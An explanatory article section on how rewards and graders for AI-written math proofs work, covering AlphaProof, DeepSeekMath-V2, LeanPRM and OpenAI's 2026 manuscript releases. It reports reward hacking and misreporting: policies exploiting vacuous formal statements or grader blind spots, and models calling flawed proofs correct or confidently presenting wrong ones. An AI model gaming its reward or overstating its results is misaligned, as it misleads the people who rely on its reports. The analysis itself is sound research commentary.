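| Grader | DeepSeek-R1 (May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 |
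| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 |

QwQ ranked first of 11 models when o3-mini graded the proofs. A developer who used o3-mini's marks to choose among proofs would have picked QwQ's nearly worthless ones over the best available. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but they were biased towards solutions by OpenAI's models, which received 41.3% more points.

### AlphaProof and the exact reward

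Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A user states a theorem in it and then applies tactics, small programs that each transform the goals, the statements that remain to be proved. For the sum formula, an induction tactic replaces the goal with two new ones, the formula for the starting case and the step from n to n + 1. When no goals remain, a small trusted part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof.

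Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to choose these tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that takes the current goals and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how much work remains. An AlphaZero-style tree search uses both. Lean runs each proposed tactic and either returns the new goals or reports an error.

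Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof that needs five more tactics has a value of −5, and shorter proofs have higher values. When a tactic splits the goal, the search has to prove all the parts, and the value is that of the part with the longest proof. If the base case needs one tactic and the induction step needs four, the value after the split is −4, whereas adding the parts would give −5. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

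This search avoids the main weakness of the tree searches over prose. Of the three first steps for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, Lean would immediately reject the one with the miscounted pairs. It would accept both pairing the numbers and adding them one by one, so the network still has to learn which valid step is promising. But if the network overrates a branch, the search only wastes computation, because a high score doesn't make an incomplete proof count as finished. The software does have to reject proofs containing "sorry", a placeholder Lean provides for missing steps.

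AlphaProof's network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had formalised, so a language model translated about 1 million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed.

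A mistranslated problem does little harm here, because the label is still correct for the formal statement. If the translator had the sum stop at n − 1, the formula would be false, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving it.

An exact reward doesn't help if the policy never finds a proof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before and while it attempts the target. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computation on Google's TPU chips. The problems are from past contests of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest.

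| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from two minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computation by 360 and adds about 11 points on each set. Results also depend heavily on the subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

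Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, scoring 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof's three solutions each took two to three days, and it solved neither combinatorics problem. Four of the problems it attempted asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, another language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A proof checker can therefore help rule out wrong answers without an answer key.

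### Proving the wrong statement

Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand because accuracy matters when someone wants to know whether a particular claim is true. A bad translation is harmless when it is used only as a training exercise.

The claim that every number x strictly between 1 and 2 satisfies x² > 3 is false, since 1.5² is 2.25. But if the translation declares x to be a whole number, the formal statement is vacuously true because no such x exists. Lean will correctly accept a proof of it, and a careless reader could take that as confirmation of the false claim.

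If a policy trained to get proofs accepted also writes the formal statements, training can reward it for finding such loopholes. Checking a statement usually takes much less reading than checking its proof, but in research mathematics it may require an expert who knows every definition involved. People using a proof checker therefore still need to judge the statement, but not the argument.

Formal proofs also need existing definitions. Another system handled geometry instead of AlphaProof because Lean's mathematical library was poorly suited to olympiad geometry. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be even harder, because it involves creating new concepts as well as solving problems with known ones.

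### A reward model that grades prose

DeepSeek instead trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) to write proofs in ordinary language, using a generative reward model. (This is a different group from the Shao and colleagues who tested random rewards.) The team started with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and experts scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

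The team then trained a grader by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the grader earns

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its output has the required format. It never sees a reference solution, which matters for problems that nobody has solved.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader that correctly gives a proof 0 gets full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The criticism would be a false positive, like a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Experts therefore also scored the grader's written analyses, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. The grader's reward was then the score reward multiplied by the second model's rating.

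On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's scores did not change. The ratings came from the second model, which had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could reflect that model's biases. Expert ratings of the same analyses would have been better evidence.

### Training the policy to admit mistakes

The policy's reward for a proof is the grader's score. DeepSeek found that a policy asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

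total reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score for it, and m is the rating, from 0 to 1, of the policy's written self-assessment.

A policy earns nothing if it writes a fatally flawed proof and claims it is perfect, but 0.24 if it admits the flaw and explains it well. For a proof with minor errors, it earns up to 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 if it claims perfection. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so finding and repairing a fault earns a higher reward than admitting it. However, the policy also earns 1 if it claims perfection for a flawed proof and the grader misses the flaw, because the formula rewards agreement with the grader, which is the same as honesty only when the grader is right.

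A system that can recognise its own failures is useful even when it can't find a correct proof. OpenAI's system for the 2025 IMO gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with two members of the team, Scientific American presented this as a major step towards reducing false claims. DeepSeekMath-V2 also failed that problem, but Shao and colleagues report that when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it could typically identify the real faults in its proof.

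### How more grading produces new labels

As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to spot and the grader needs new training examples, which experts can supply only slowly. The team's pipeline instead has the grader analyse each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the second model checks that report several times, and the report counts only if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

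An example with invented figures shows why this needs both stages. Suppose a single analysis finds a subtle flaw 30% of the time. Eight independent analyses will find it at least once 94% of the time. But if each analysis also has a 10% chance of raising a false complaint about a sound proof, eight of them will raise at least one 57% of the time. If the second model lets through one false complaint in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 8%.

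These calculations assume that the analyses make independent mistakes. If the grader shares a blind spot with the policy, eight analyses are no more likely than one to catch the flaw. The pipeline then labels the proof correct, and the next grader is trained on that label. Automatic labels replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement between these labels and expert judgments.

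The finished model can grade its own proofs while searching. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs in the pool, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that listed faults, and wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

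A search this large could easily find proofs that pass only because the grader makes errors, so human experts' judgments of the selected proofs are the most informative result. The experts judged that the model had fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 IMO, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On these 24 problems, at least, heavy selection on the reward model's score usually led to proofs that experts accepted.

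*DeepSeekMath-V2* also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of the team's own problems. This comparison deserves less weight because the system's own grader marked the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained only its own model to satisfy that grader.

### Using Lean to label prose

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses Lean to label the steps of prose proofs, then trains a reward model on the prose and the labels but not on the formal versions of the proofs.

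Claude models tried to prove about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements. For each step, the model wrote a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean code that carries it out. It got no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would have fixed the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Lean then ran the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.

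Code can fail even if the mathematics is sound, for example because it applies a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. A second model call therefore processes Lean's error message, tries once to repair syntax errors and classifies the failure. It also discards proofs whose prose and code do not match. After further filtering, the dataset has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

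The labels are less exact than Lean. To check them, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs from before the final filtering, without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from formalisation. In the two largest remaining categories, Opus 5 still judged 26 of 60 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. A Lean proof that compiles is therefore good evidence that the prose is right, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

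The labels were useful despite this noise. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on these labels and on the human labels of PRM800K, with 500 updates each. The reward model writes out its reasoning before labelling the steps. The table compares the two trained models with the untrained model and two commercial models that got only instructions. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench test judgments of whole proofs. Their balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on incorrect proofs, so guessing scores 50%.

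| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

Lean labels worked better for proofs, while human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Part of the difference may be due to the subject matter. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a model on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean and how much from training on proofs.

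They also trained a copy of the Qwen model to solve problems. Its accuracy on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at judging proofs. Among finished models, those that solve more problems tend to be better judges, but training one skill evidently doesn't automatically improve the other.

The improvement in selection was small. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. When choosing among 16 proofs of the same problem, the reward model trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. One likely reason is that a model can score well on a mixed set of proofs by recognising hard problems, on which nearly every proof is wrong, but this doesn't help it choose between proofs of the same problem.

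The commercial models' scores show how much grading has improved since 2025, though the tests differ from the USAMO experiment. But as with the accept-or-reject scorer described earlier, this accuracy isn't enough when correct proofs are rare. If only 1% of proofs are correct, as may well be true for an open research problem, and a grader accepts 85% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones, only about 5% of the proofs it accepts will be correct.

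### Research problems

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems released in early 2026. According to The Sociable, the organisers found that publicly available models confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI ran an internal model on the set and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one claim. Experts had also reviewed outputs and asked the model to expand on some of them, so the result depends on their selection and questioning as well as on the model.

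Formal proofs offer a way around this bottleneck. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested the approach on open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a project involving several of AlphaProof's developers. They did so because the unreliability of prose proofs limits their use in research. OpenAI used Lean differently in August 2026, when it published ten results on long-standing problems. Its model produced the arguments. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that all ten came with a formal proof that anyone can recheck by machine.

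The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

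The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), all three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that its own audit found it.

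Early opinions from mathematicians are mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A Lean proof wouldn't have helped that reader much, because it can establish that a theorem is true but, like any correctness label, doesn't rank a clear proof above an obscure one.

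Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, which is only a lower bound on the share with fatal errors, since experts may need months or years to review major results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

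Others can verify a result with a Lean proof even if the company discloses little about how its system found the proof. Anyone can rerun the checker, and an expert can read the formal statement to make sure it is the intended one. These checks establish the theorem regardless of how many attempts the model needed.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating claims about the system itself as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The number of attempts matters for judging a reward model, because a policy that produces one good proof in a thousand depends much more on how proofs are selected than a policy that is usually right.

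The published totals don't give a success rate either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough, and one group of manuscripts can cover several problems. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failed manuscripts would be at least as useful, since they would show how often the model presents a wrong proof as a finished one. Outsiders set the ten First Proof problems in advance, so a claim of five solutions also showed how many problems were left unsolved.
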